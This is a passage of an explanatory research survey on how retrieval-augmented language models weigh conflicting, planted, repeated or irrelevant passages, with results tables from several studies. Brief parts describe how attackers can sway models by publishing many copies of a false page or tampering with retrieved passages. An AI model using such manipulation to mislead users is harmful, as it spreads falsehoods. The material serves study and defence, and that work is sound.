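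NewsGuard's own August 2024 test offers a closer comparison. Chatbots gave false answers to 18% of prompts then, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, and to 35% a year later. Over that year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained access to live web search. Among the prompts they did answer, the share of false replies rose less sharply, from about 26% to 35%. If all the remaining answers were corrections, those rose too, from 51% to 65% of all prompts.

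Whether a model repeats a false claim can depend on the product and the language of the question. For example, Chinese state media exaggerated the number of people who signed a petition against Taiwan's president. In NPR's test in English, ChatGPT said the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. In a separate test in Mandarin, NewsGuard found that DeepSeek repeated the claim and cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot repeated it from a site in a network of fake news outlets.

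## Which features of a passage make a model believe it

Search results often disagree, so a model that answers from them has to rely on some passages over others. A careful reader would ask who made each claim, what evidence supports it, and whether the sources reached it independently. Researchers usually test what sways a model by giving it conflicting passages and changing one feature at a time.

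### Resemblance to the question

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, one passage for each side and told them to answer only from the text. A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model gave that passage's answer:

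$$\mathrm{WR}(p_{\text{yes}},q)=\mathbb E_{p\sim\mathcal P_{q,\text{no}}}\big[\mathbf 1[f(p_{\text{yes}},p,q)=\text{yes}]\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model's answer to question $q$, $\mathcal P_{q,\text{no}}$ is the set of passages that argue for "no", and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the model answers "yes" and 0 otherwise. Each passage was paired with at least five opposing passages, and each pair was shown in both orders.

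For four of the five models, the win rate rose strongly with the passage's similarity in meaning to the question. GPT-4 was the exception, but its result rests on only 38 passages, against 242 to 334 for the others. Reading difficulty and range of vocabulary made no difference.

Passages close to the question might also contain better arguments, so Wan and colleagues had a language model edit the passages that supported "yes". Some edits imitated signs of credibility, such as scientific references, technical vocabulary or an objective tone. Others made the passage more relevant, for example by adding keywords or an opening line that stated the question. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with the control, the edits for relevance significantly raised the win rate, while the edits for style mostly left it unchanged or lowered it.

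The edit to the opening line is the most informative, because it adds no evidence and leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. Another edit added a sentence stating the passage's answer, which may have worked because the models had to answer from the text. The models may have been right to ignore the added references, since the instructions for that edit were to leave the content unchanged. They also received no web addresses or publication dates, so they had little chance to judge a page by its publisher.

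A passage's resemblance to the question is a good sign that it is relevant, but the Paris and Tokyo sentences show that resemblance doesn't help tell which relevant passages are true.

### Text that a model wrote

When a language model writes a passage to help answer a question, the passage usually resembles the question closely. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested such passages against retrieved ones. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models each wrote a background passage for every question, and the researchers paired it with the top Wikipedia passage from a retriever. They kept only the questions for which one passage alone led the model to the right answer and the other alone led it to a wrong one. They also randomised the order of the passages and kept the average difference in length below 3%.

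On Natural Questions, GPT-4 answered 91% correctly when only the model-written passage was right, but 18% when only the retrieved passage was right. It had answered all of the questions in that second group correctly when given the retrieved passage alone. GPT-3.5 and the larger Llama 2 model had similar gaps, and the smaller Llama 2 model scored 71% and 22%.

GPT-3.5 preferred passages it had written to retrieved ones even when neither matched its closed-book answer, the one it gave without any passage. On such questions, it followed its own passage 68% of the time and the retrieved one 13% of the time, and gave its closed-book answer less than 1% of the time. This suggests that agreement with what a model already knows doesn't fully explain why it prefers its own text. Models also preferred text by other models to retrieved text, though usually less strongly than they preferred their own.

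One of the two likely causes the researchers identified is the passage's similarity to the question. On the TriviaQA questions for which the model-written passage was wrong, it still overlapped with the question's wording about twice as much as the retrieved passage did. The larger this difference, the stronger the preference for the model-written passage tended to be. This is only a correlation, because the researchers found it hard to get models to write a passage that contained an answer but did not resemble the question.

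The other cause is that retrievers return pieces of documents, while a model writes a complete passage. To test this, the researchers had the models write longer passages, then cut them to the length of the retrieved ones, either at the end of a sentence or wherever the limit fell. They compared only questions to which all versions were about equally similar. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the model-written passage, out of those that followed either passage.

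| Model-written passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written to the right length | 87.6 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| Longer text, cut at the end of a sentence | 74.3 | 62.8 | 79.0 | 63.9 |
| Longer text, cut at the length limit | 74.0 | 61.0 | 78.3 | 63.9 |

Ending mid-sentence, the most visible difference from ordinary prose, lowered a passage's win rate by at most two percentage points, while losing the rest of the passage lowered it by 3 to 18 points. A cut can remove content as well as change form, since the missing text may have explained or supported the answer. The result therefore better supports the idea that models make less use of text that is incomplete in meaning, and gives little support to the idea that they make less use of retrieved text because it looks broken. Even the cut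 passages won most of the time, so incompleteness explains only part of the preference.

A careful reader also has reason to prefer a complete passage, because it is more likely to include the date or condition that makes a claim true. But completeness is a poor guide when a model wrote one of the passages from memory, because a model can write a complete, fluent and relevant paragraph about something false. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* warns that search engines will increasingly return such text.

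### Named sources and confident wording

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether models use the name of a source when they have one. It gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, organisations and products. The tables in each pair differed in a single fact, such as a date of birth, and both values were plausible. Stored knowledge could not favour either table, and the table format removed differences in style. The named sources, such as a town's civil registry or a random social media username, were also invented.

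If $C$ is a pair of tables without sources and $C'$ is the same pair with sources, the source preference is

$$\mathrm{SP}=P(A\mid C')-P(A\mid C)$$

where $A$ is the first table's answer. A preference of 10 points means that the source labels raised the probability of that answer from, say, 50% to 60%. The researchers averaged this over 7,440 pairs in both orders.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All of them tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Many careful readers would rank unfamiliar sources similarly if they had no other information, although agencies can be wrong and a private individual may be the only witness.

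The preference can also be weak. In Gemma 3 4B, labelling a table as the work of a government agency gave it a 29.6-point advantage over a table with no source, but only a 3.4-point advantage over a table from a social media user.

Wan and colleagues' models largely ignored signs of credibility, while the models Schuster and colleagues tested used them. The latter models were newer and saw explicit source labels, which are easier to use than references buried in prose. The conflicting tables they saw also matched the question equally well, so the models could not use resemblance to the question to choose between them. Source labels may matter mainly when the stronger cues are tied.

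The wording of a claim also affects whether models accept it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and analysed the responses of 16 models, using only facts that each model knew. They ranked the phrasings by how often a model accepted the claim. Statements citing an authority, such as the World Factbook, ranked higher than chance would predict. Statements that the capital of France "might be" London, or that someone's brother believes it is, ranked lower.

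A careful reader would make the same distinctions, if the cited authority exists and made the claim. However, commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and the tone adults use with small children also ranked high, though neither is evidence that a statement is true. Each statement appeared alone before the question, as if a user had typed it, so the results may not apply to wording inside a long retrieved passage.

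### Repetition and independent agreement

Agreement between independent sources is strong evidence, while copies of one report add little. Schuster and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction. They gave models a government table and a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways. The results table shows the average change in the models' preference for each presentation, relative to a single social media table.

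| Social media claim | Change in preference, points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |

Every model switched to the social media claim in both arrangements with a second table. When one table named both users, the models stayed with the government's claim. A second copy of the text therefore mattered far more than a second source. Telling the models that simple repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

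Attention may explain this. If an attention head matches the answers in three tables equally well, each table's answer gets a third of the weight, so an answer that appears in two tables gets two thirds, regardless of who supplied it. If one table names both users, each answer appears once and gets half the weight. Nobody has tested whether this is the cause. The probabilistic account predicts a similar error because it adds up the evidence from each passage as if the passages were independent.

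The GroupQA test in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* used web passages on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions. For a sample of 200 questions, models received up to ten passages that opposed their closed-book answers. The passages either came from different documents or were paraphrases of a single document. The table shows how often models changed their answers and the average number of passages it took when they did.

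| Model | Changed answer, different documents | Changed answer, paraphrases | Passages needed, different documents | Passages needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed the models' answers more often than different documents did, by 6 to 12 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, different documents were more effective when the model had only one or two passages, and paraphrases became more effective as the number grew. With 200 questions, the smaller differences could partly be noise, although the direction was the same for all four models.

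The comparison is also confounded, because a GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases while the different documents came from the web. A preference for model-written text could account for some of the gain. Schuster and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by repeating the same table, so it gives stronger evidence that repetition itself matters.

Repetition is a reasonable guide to whether a claim is true if the passages come from authors who checked the claim separately, but an attacker can exploit this by publishing many versions of the same page.

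The order of the passages also mattered, though less. When GroupQA gave models one passage for each side, they were more likely to keep their original answer if the passage supporting it came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, this order raised the probability of keeping the answer by 3.5%. Retrievers usually rank passages by closeness to the question, not by reliability, so a passage's coming first is usually not a good reason to give it more weight.

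### The user's text and the database's text

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, tested what happens when text from the user conflicts with text retrieved from a database. They took Wikipedia passages that answered a question, replaced the answer with another of the same kind, and had a model reword the altered passage. The original and reworded passages otherwise contained the same information. The researchers put one in the prompt as retrieved text and the other in the user's message.

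The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, depending on which passage was false and which came first.

| Model | Database false, database first | Database false, user first | User false, database first | User false, user first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| Gemma | 10.5 | 11.4 | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.9 | 8.5 | 24.1 | 20.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.2 | 9.7 | 16.1 | 14.7 |
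| Mistral | 2.5 | 4.1 | 19.8 | 15.5 |
| Vicuna | 9.7 | 18.6 | 32.8 | 20.1 |

Every model made more errors when the false passage came from the user than when it came from the database. In a smaller test, the newer Llama 3 8B made errors 21.5% of the time when the user's passage was false and 6.1% of the time when the database's passage was false.

Li and colleagues call this "authority bias" and attribute it to undue trust in the user as a human, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The user's message asked the model to read the user's paragraphs and answer from them, so a model that followed those paragraphs was partly following instructions. Position also played a part. The gap shrank for all six models when the user's text came first, and Vicuna's fell from 23.1 points to 1.5, although Li and colleagues conclude that order was not a significant factor. The arithmetic experiments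 described earlier are also evidence against a general trust in humans, since models there discounted their own answers more when a value came from a tool than when it came from a user.

Favouring the user's text makes sense when users describe their own circumstances, but when a claim is about a public fact, a careful reader would want to know where the user found it.

### What models can still tell apart

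In GroupQA, models detected a conflict between passages at least 89.8% of the time and identified which side a passage took at least 76.2% of the time. Models can also reject some falsehoods. Llama 3 8B's error rate fell from 21.5% to 6.5% when the false answer in the user's text was the wrong kind of thing, such as a day of the week in place of a means of transport. In ClashEval, models also rejected large alterations more often than small ones.

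Models find it much harder to detect a false passage when it is plausible. Li and colleagues asked five models which of two passages was more credible, telling them which came from the user and which from the database. The models chose correctly 49 to 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Given only the correct passage, they answered 88 to 94% of the questions correctly, which suggests that they had trouble choosing between the passages, not reading them. Many of the questions concern details that a small model may never have learned, in which case nothing in the text would reveal which passage was false.

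In such a case, a model should say that the evidence doesn't settle the question, but models seldom do. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with "Can't be answered" as a third option. Even when the tables had no sources, and so there was no reason to prefer either one, 8 of the 13 models gave this option a probability below 10%.

Models therefore do discriminate between passages, but much of the time they use the wrong signals. They can use stored knowledge when a false claim contradicts it, and a source's name when other cues are equal. When claims are all plausible, models are swayed by how closely a passage fits the question, how complete it is and how often its claim appears, none of which shows that the claim is true. A source's name is the most sensible cue tested, but a second copy of the rival claim was enough to override it.

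Asking a model which passage mattered doesn't give a reliable answer. When GroupQA asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its answer most, the model chose correctly for 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Asking models to reason step by step changed the average probability of "yes" by less than half a point. But the models had already answered before they were asked to reason, and an average can hide changes in opposite directions, so this result doesn't show how well models weigh sources when they reason first.

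## What irrelevant passages do to answers

A passage can lower accuracy without stating anything false, as the sentence about Lyon might. Search results contain many such distractors.

### Scoring a passage by whether the model declines

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measure how strongly an irrelevant passage tempts a model to answer. They give the model one question and one passage. The instructions are to answer from the passage, to leave its own knowledge aside, and to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. For a question $q$ and an irrelevant passage $p$, the distracting effect is

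$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-p_{\text{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

A program puts "NO-RESPONSE" where the answer would go, runs the model once, and reads the probability that the model gave to the first token of that phrase, so the model doesn't have to write anything. To make sure the passages are irrelevant, the researchers exclude any that contain the correct answer or that a separate model judges to imply it.

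One test question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*). An irrelevant passage says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given this passage, Llama 3.2 3B assigned "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.032, so the distracting effect was $1-0.032=0.968$. Llama 3.3 70B assigned "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.957, so the effect was 0.043. Another passage, about films that used other songs by the same singer, had effects of 0.023 and 0.000 on the two models, respectively.

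The researchers call a passage a hard distractor for a model if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2. They added one distractor, either hard or weak, to prompts that contained the correct passage, and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. The table shows percent accuracy on Natural Questions with the correct passage alone, and how many percentage points accuracy fell with each kind of distractor.

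| Model | Accuracy, correct passage only | Points lost, weak distractor | Points lost, hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A single hard distractor lowered the models' scores by between 5.9 and 11.5 points, even though the answer was in the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model lost almost as many points as the 8-billion one. In the song example, Falcon 3 3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" with the correct passage in its prompt, although the distractor explicitly rules out that answer.

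Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote some of the study's candidate distractors rather than their coming from a search. These included passages that describe a hypothetical case or tentatively offer a wrong answer, so invented claims may have caused part of the loss. But the most distracting passages came most often from ordinary search. For Llama 3.1 8B, the top irrelevant result from a search with reranking (a second program that reorders the results more carefully) was the most distracting of eight candidates, or tied for most distracting, on 52% of questions.

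Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those further down, and the top ones were even more distracting after reranking. A passage that passes both search and reranking without containing the answer has to resemble the question closely, and that resemblance also draws the model's attention. These results are averages over irrelevant passages only, so they don't show that reranking lowers accuracy overall. The researchers also tried searching for text close to the question but far from its answer, by subtracting the answer's embedding from the question's. The passages they found this way were less distracting than those from ordinary search, which suggests that a passage distracts more when it also resembles the answer.

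Amiraz and colleagues argue that how distracting a passage is depends mainly on the passage rather than the model, since the models tended to rank passages similarly. But the rank correlations between models ranged from 0.47 to 0.76, so two models can still differ substantially on a single passage, as the two Llama models did on the song passage.

The score is also an imperfect measure of distraction, because a model can fail to decline without being misled. Falcon 3 3B often ignored the instruction to decline, whatever the passage. If a model read the Lyon sentence and answered "Paris" from memory, the passage would also get a high score. Amiraz and colleagues respond that they compare only passages for the same question, so a habit of answering from memory should affect all their scores equally. That may not hold if some passages help the model recall the answer more than others. The accuracy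 test is better evidence, because it shows that high-scoring passages lead to more wrong answers.

### When the passages are not enough to answer

A search usually returns several passages, and the answer may depend on combining them. Joren, Zhang and colleagues therefore judge the retrieved text as a whole in *Sufficient Context* (2024). They call the text sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text.

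The definition doesn't require $A'$ to be true. The Tokyo passage is sufficient for the question about France's capital, and the Lyon passage is not. Because truth isn't required, a program can apply the test during use, when nobody has supplied the correct answer, but the test can't detect falsehoods. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory counts as insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

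To label large numbers of questions, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt with one worked example. The prompt tells the model to list the smaller questions it needs to settle, answer each from the text, and then give a verdict. On 115 difficult cases that people had labelled, the model matched the human labels 93% of the time. Checking only whether the text contained the known answer matched them 81% of the time.

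The next table uses the human labels. Its first three columns of figures cover the 52 questions with insufficient context, and the last covers the other 63. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 3.2 |
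| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 | 25.4 |

When the text was insufficient, the models usually declined to answer, but they still answered wrongly 15 to 40% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made few errors when the text was sufficient and many when it wasn't. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash made errors at nearly the same rate in both cases, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed most of their mistakes. There were so few questions that each one accounts for about two percentage points.

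Joren and colleagues also found that models refused to answer less often when given retrieved text. The refusal rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Much of this fall is desirable because many of the passages contained the answer. The researchers suggest that any context may also raise a model's confidence, as text from Shakespeare did in Rodionov and colleagues' experiment.

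On three larger question sets, the leading models still answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly when the automatic rater had labelled the text insufficient. Some of these answers came from what the models had learned in training, and others were guesses, such as on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the text still helped by supplying one step, and the model supplied the rest. For example, for a question about which role an actress from a certain film had played in a television series, the text included the film's cast but not their other roles. A system that declined to answer whenever the text was insufficient would lose these correct answers.

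These models date from 2024, and the newer ones that Do and colleagues tested kept most of what they knew when the search failed.

### Random passages and the format of the prompt

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) reported that text unrelated to the question can improve answers. Adding random Wikipedia passages to the retrieved ones almost always raised accuracy, by up to 7 percentage points (35%) with four retrieved passages. Random Reddit posts also helped, so the gain did not depend on the extra text coming from the same collection as the answers.

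*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans et al., 2026) repeated the experiments and then changed the settings. The original study had used small models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and MPT-7B, with their weights compressed to 4 bits. It gave them the instruction and passages as raw text, without the chat template Llama 2 was trained with. The instruction asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if the passages did not contain one, and the study cut off every output after 15 tokens.

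Under these settings the effect returned, but only in some arrangements. With the correct passage next to the question, Llama 2 scored 56.5% with no random passages, 48.8% with one and 58.7% with 14. With the correct passage furthest from the question, random passages always lowered its accuracy. Distractors lowered accuracy in both positions, and a single one next to the correct passage cut it to 42.8%.

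The researchers then tested newer models with a revised prompt. The new prompt used each model's chat template, allowed 100 tokens instead of five, and removed the "NO-RES" option. The table shows the percent accuracy of uncompressed models when the correct passage was next to the question.

| Model | Original prompt, no random passages | Original prompt, 14 random passages | Revised prompt, no random passages | Revised prompt, 14 random passages |
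|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Llama 3 seems to gain 53 points from random passages under the original prompt. When Mazuryk and colleagues read its outputs, they found that 73.6% contained a row of underscores and a phrase such as "extract max 5 tokens", as though the model were continuing a form instead of filling it in. Nearly all of those outputs were wrong. Random passages made this failure less common, but they no longer helped once the revised prompt removed it.

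Changing the settings one at a time shows how the format produced the gain in Llama 2. With the chat template and the same 15-token limit, its accuracy fell to 9.1%, largely because it opened with phrases like "The answer can be found in" and reached the limit before answering. With a 100-token limit, it scored 54.7% without random passages and 68.9% with 14. More than half of its errors without random passages included "NO-RES", although the answer was in the prompt, and when the researchers deleted that option, the benefit of random passages disappeared.

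The role of numerical precision is less clear. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that compression did not cause the effect, because uncompressed models also showed it. MPT did, rising from 17.5% to 28.1% with six random passages, but in the same comparison uncompressed Llama 2 fell from 60.9% to 53.6% with 14 passages, whereas the table above shows it flat. Two runs of nominally the same setup differ by more than 7 points, about as much as the largest gain in the original study.

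In the replication, the researchers tested their revised prompts only on random passages combined with a passage known to contain the answer. They reproduced the gain from adding random text to real search results with the original prompt, but did not test whether it persists with the revised ones. With one alternative wording, which told models to reply "Unsure about answer" when unsure, Qwen2.5 still gained about two points. Random text may therefore still help slightly in some setups. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of how models read documents among distractors, still cites the original result as a sign that off-topic documents can help.

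Llama 3's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 87.0% when the prompt was revised but the questions and correct passages stayed the same, so a prompt's form can affect accuracy far more than a distractor does. Unfamiliar input explains only some of this difference, because the revision also removed a conflicting instruction and a tight length limit. If a prompt's format causes most of the errors, any change to the context can seem helpful or harmful merely because it changes how often the format causes errors. Experimenters can guard against this by repeating the comparison with the model's own chat template and enough room to answer. With the revised prompt, 14 random passages lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points, much less than one hard distractor does.

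### An instruction not to answer from memory

Some models stop answering when the passages are irrelevant. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) examines what happens when someone tampers with passages after retrieval, but its control runs also help show how irrelevant text affects answers. The model, a compressed Llama 3.1 8B, received three passages per question. There were 49 questions on well-known subjects, 37 of them distinct, and each control ran every question three times.

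| Input | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages, unaltered | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |
| True passages on other subjects | 0% | 100% |

The model scored about six points higher with no passages than with real search results. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers from memory, but replied "Not enough information" when the search results lacked the relevant text. When given passages on other subjects, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer without passages.

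The zero in the table reflects Fasolino's instructions rather than a failure of judgement by the model. The prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to say "Not enough information" if the context fell short. The model recognised every time that the passages were useless and did as instructed. The same behaviour would earn a perfect score in the company-handbook assistant described earlier.

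The comparison between 83.7% and 77.6% needs care for the same reason. A model with no passages can't follow an instruction to use only the passages, so Fasolino told it to use its own knowledge instead. The gap, 9 of 147 runs on one small model, therefore combines the effect of the text with the effect of the instruction. A useful extra control would supply the irrelevant passages and allow the model to answer from memory. If the model still declined to answer, the passages would be the cause.

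Much of the accuracy lost in Fasolino's tampering tests came from refusals by a model that was not allowed to answer from its training. With one, two and three altered passages, the model lost 36, 54 and 72% of the answers it would otherwise have got right, but its answers contained the false detail in only 11, 24 and 15% of runs. Refusals rose from 35% with one altered passage to 63% with three.

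Amiraz and colleagues gave their models nearly the same instruction as in Fasolino's test, but they gave the best possible score for declining to answer after an irrelevant passage, which Fasolino's test counts as a lost answer. Accuracy alone can't reconcile the two, so a study has to report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and state what the prompt allowed.

### Good averages and lost answers

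A rising average can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tracked how 11 models answered each of 1,500 questions. For each question, they retrieved between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages with two retrievers and presented them in the original order, in reverse and shuffled.

Let $f(q,k,o)$ be 1 if the model answers question $q$ correctly with $k$ passages in order $o$, and 0 if it doesn't. The closed-book result is $f(q,0)$. The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which retrieval does at least as well as no retrieval:

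$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{1}{|Q||K||O|}\sum_{q,k,o}\mathbf 1\big[f(q,k,o)\ge f(q,0)\big]$$

$Q$, $K$ and $O$ are the sets of questions, passage counts and orders. Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases in which a larger number of passages does at least as well as every smaller number:

$$\mathrm{RSR}=\frac{1}{|Q|(|K|-1)|O|}\sum_{q,o}\sum_{i>1}\mathbf 1\big[f(q,k_i,o)\ge f(q,k_j,o)\text{ for all }j<i\big]$$

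Retrieval order robustness uses the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the results across the orders:

$$\mathrm{ROR}=\frac{1}{|Q||K|}\sum_{q,k}\big(1-2\,\sigma_{o}[f(q,k,o)]\big)$$

Suppose that, with the passages in one order, a model answers a question correctly with 5, 10, 25, 75 and 100 passages but not with 50, and also answers it correctly closed-book. Its no-degradation rate is 5/6. Its size robustness is 4/5, because only the step to 50 passages did worse than a smaller number. If the model is right in two of the three orders at some passage count, $\sigma$ is about 0.47 and the order score is about 0.06. An average order score of 0.9 would mean that order changed the outcome in roughly one case in ten.

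All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Most models' average accuracy also rose with more passages. Cao and colleagues contrast this with the weak robustness found in tests that use artificial documents. The passages Cao and colleagues used came from Wikipedia, which contains far fewer falsehoods and arguments than the Reddit posts in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, where no model gained from retrieval.

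A model can also score well on the no-degradation rate by doing badly without retrieval, because every question it gets wrong closed-book counts as a success. Mistral Large did worse with retrieval than closed-book on about 14% of questions. For a model that could answer 60% of the questions closed-book, that would mean losing nearly a quarter of its correct answers. Larger models answer more questions correctly without retrieval, so they have more correct answers to lose, which helps explain why they sometimes scored lower than smaller ones.

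Mistral Large scored lower with retrieval than without it, because it lost more correct answers than it gained. It beat o3-mini closed-book but fell below it with retrieval. Cao and colleagues calculated that each model would have gained about 12 points if retrieval had never made it lose a correct answer. The full gain isn't achievable in practice, because the calculation uses the correct answers to decide when to ignore the passages.

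Changing the number or order of the passages led to the same trade-off. Each change lost some correct answers and gained others, and no single order was best for every question. Adding the model's closed-book answer to the prompt as a draft made results more consistent, but could lower the best accuracy a model reached with retrieval.

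## Training and filtering methods that help models weigh retrieved text

If models mishandle retrieved text because they have had little practice with imperfect passages, training on such passages should help. Training on accurate passages alone should be enough if models are just unfamiliar with retrieved text, but not if they have learned to trust it. Two of the training studies compared training on accurate passages with training on imperfect ones, so their results are evidence about the cause of the problem as well as about the methods.

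### Training examples from plain text

Xu and colleagues concluded that pre-training teaches a model to treat retrieved text as a prefix to continue, and they designed a training method, INFO-RAG, in response. The method needs no questions or human labels. A program takes 15 consecutive sentences from a Wikipedia article, picks one, and cuts it between one third and two thirds of the way through. The prompt contains some version of the 15 sentences, in place of retrieved passages, followed by the first part of the cut sentence, which the model has to complete.

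| Task | Text in place of retrieved passages | Share of training batches |
|---|---|---|
| Select and copy | All 15 sentences, including the full target sentence | 20% |
| Correct and complete | All 15 sentences, with some words masked or replaced | 40% |
| Contextual stimulation | The other 14 sentences | 40% |

For the correct-and-complete task, the program is designed to damage words that carry information. It compares the model's prediction at the last layer with its predictions in the lower half of the network, and treats the half of the tokens with the largest differences as informative. It then selects 30% of those tokens, masks 50% of the selection, replaces 40% with random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. Overall, this replaces about 6% of all tokens and masks another 7.5%.

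Xu and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 2 this way and tested them on 11 datasets for tasks including question answering, dialogue and code generation. Their average score was 9.39%, or about 3.6 points, higher than with ordinary RAG. The 13-billion-parameter chat model's average rose from 43.2 to 46.6. Training the same model on ordinary Wikipedia text instead lowered its average to 42.9, so extra exposure to Wikipedia doesn't explain the gain.

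They also trained that model on each task alone. The table shows its percentage accuracy on Natural Questions when the passages contained the right answer, a false phrase of the same kind in its place, or no answer.

| Training | Right answer in passages | False answer in its place | No answer in passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 30.7 | 6.2 |
| Select and copy only | 69.6 | 25.4 | 0.1 |
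| Correct and complete only | 70.4 | 32.7 | 4.5 |
| Contextual stimulation only | 72.5 | 31.8 | 8.9 |
| All three | 73.7 | 33.9 | 8.4 |

When the text always contained the right words, training barely changed accuracy with good passages and made the model worse with false or useless ones. The learned-trust explanation predicts this pattern. Xu and colleagues attribute it to overfitting on a task that is too simple. Their account is compatible with learned trust, because the simple solution is to copy the text.

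The results also give some evidence that the training transfers to an unfamiliar kind of noise, since the training text contained random wrong tokens and the test passages contained plausible wrong answers. But this model's accuracy on passages with false answers improved by only about three points, and it still got two thirds of those questions wrong. It may never have been able to answer some of them, because the researchers did not sort the questions by whether the model could answer them without a passage. The 13-billion-parameter base model improved much more on passages with false answers, from 18.5 to 27.6%, but its accuracy with good passages fell from 65.9 to 65.0%. The smaller base model also lost about a point with good passages.

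### Random passages and an entailment filter

In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) measured how much irrelevant passages reduced the accuracy of a model without extra training, and compared two remedies. They gave Llama 2 13B questions from five datasets. Questions in Natural Questions need one search each. Those in the other four need several steps, so the model writes sub-questions and a program runs a search for each one. The questions in 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle state the steps ("Where was the place of death of Isabella of Bourbon's father?"), while those in StrategyQA and Fermi leave them implicit ("Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult black rhinoceros?").

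The model received either the top Google result from Wikipedia or a random passage, which was the top result for a different question. The last two columns show the results with the researchers' filter added. Scores are out of 100.

| Question set | No passage | Top result | Random passage | Top result, filtered | Random passage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 22.0 | 37.0 | 29.4 |
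| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 17.5 | 39.0 | 32.0 |
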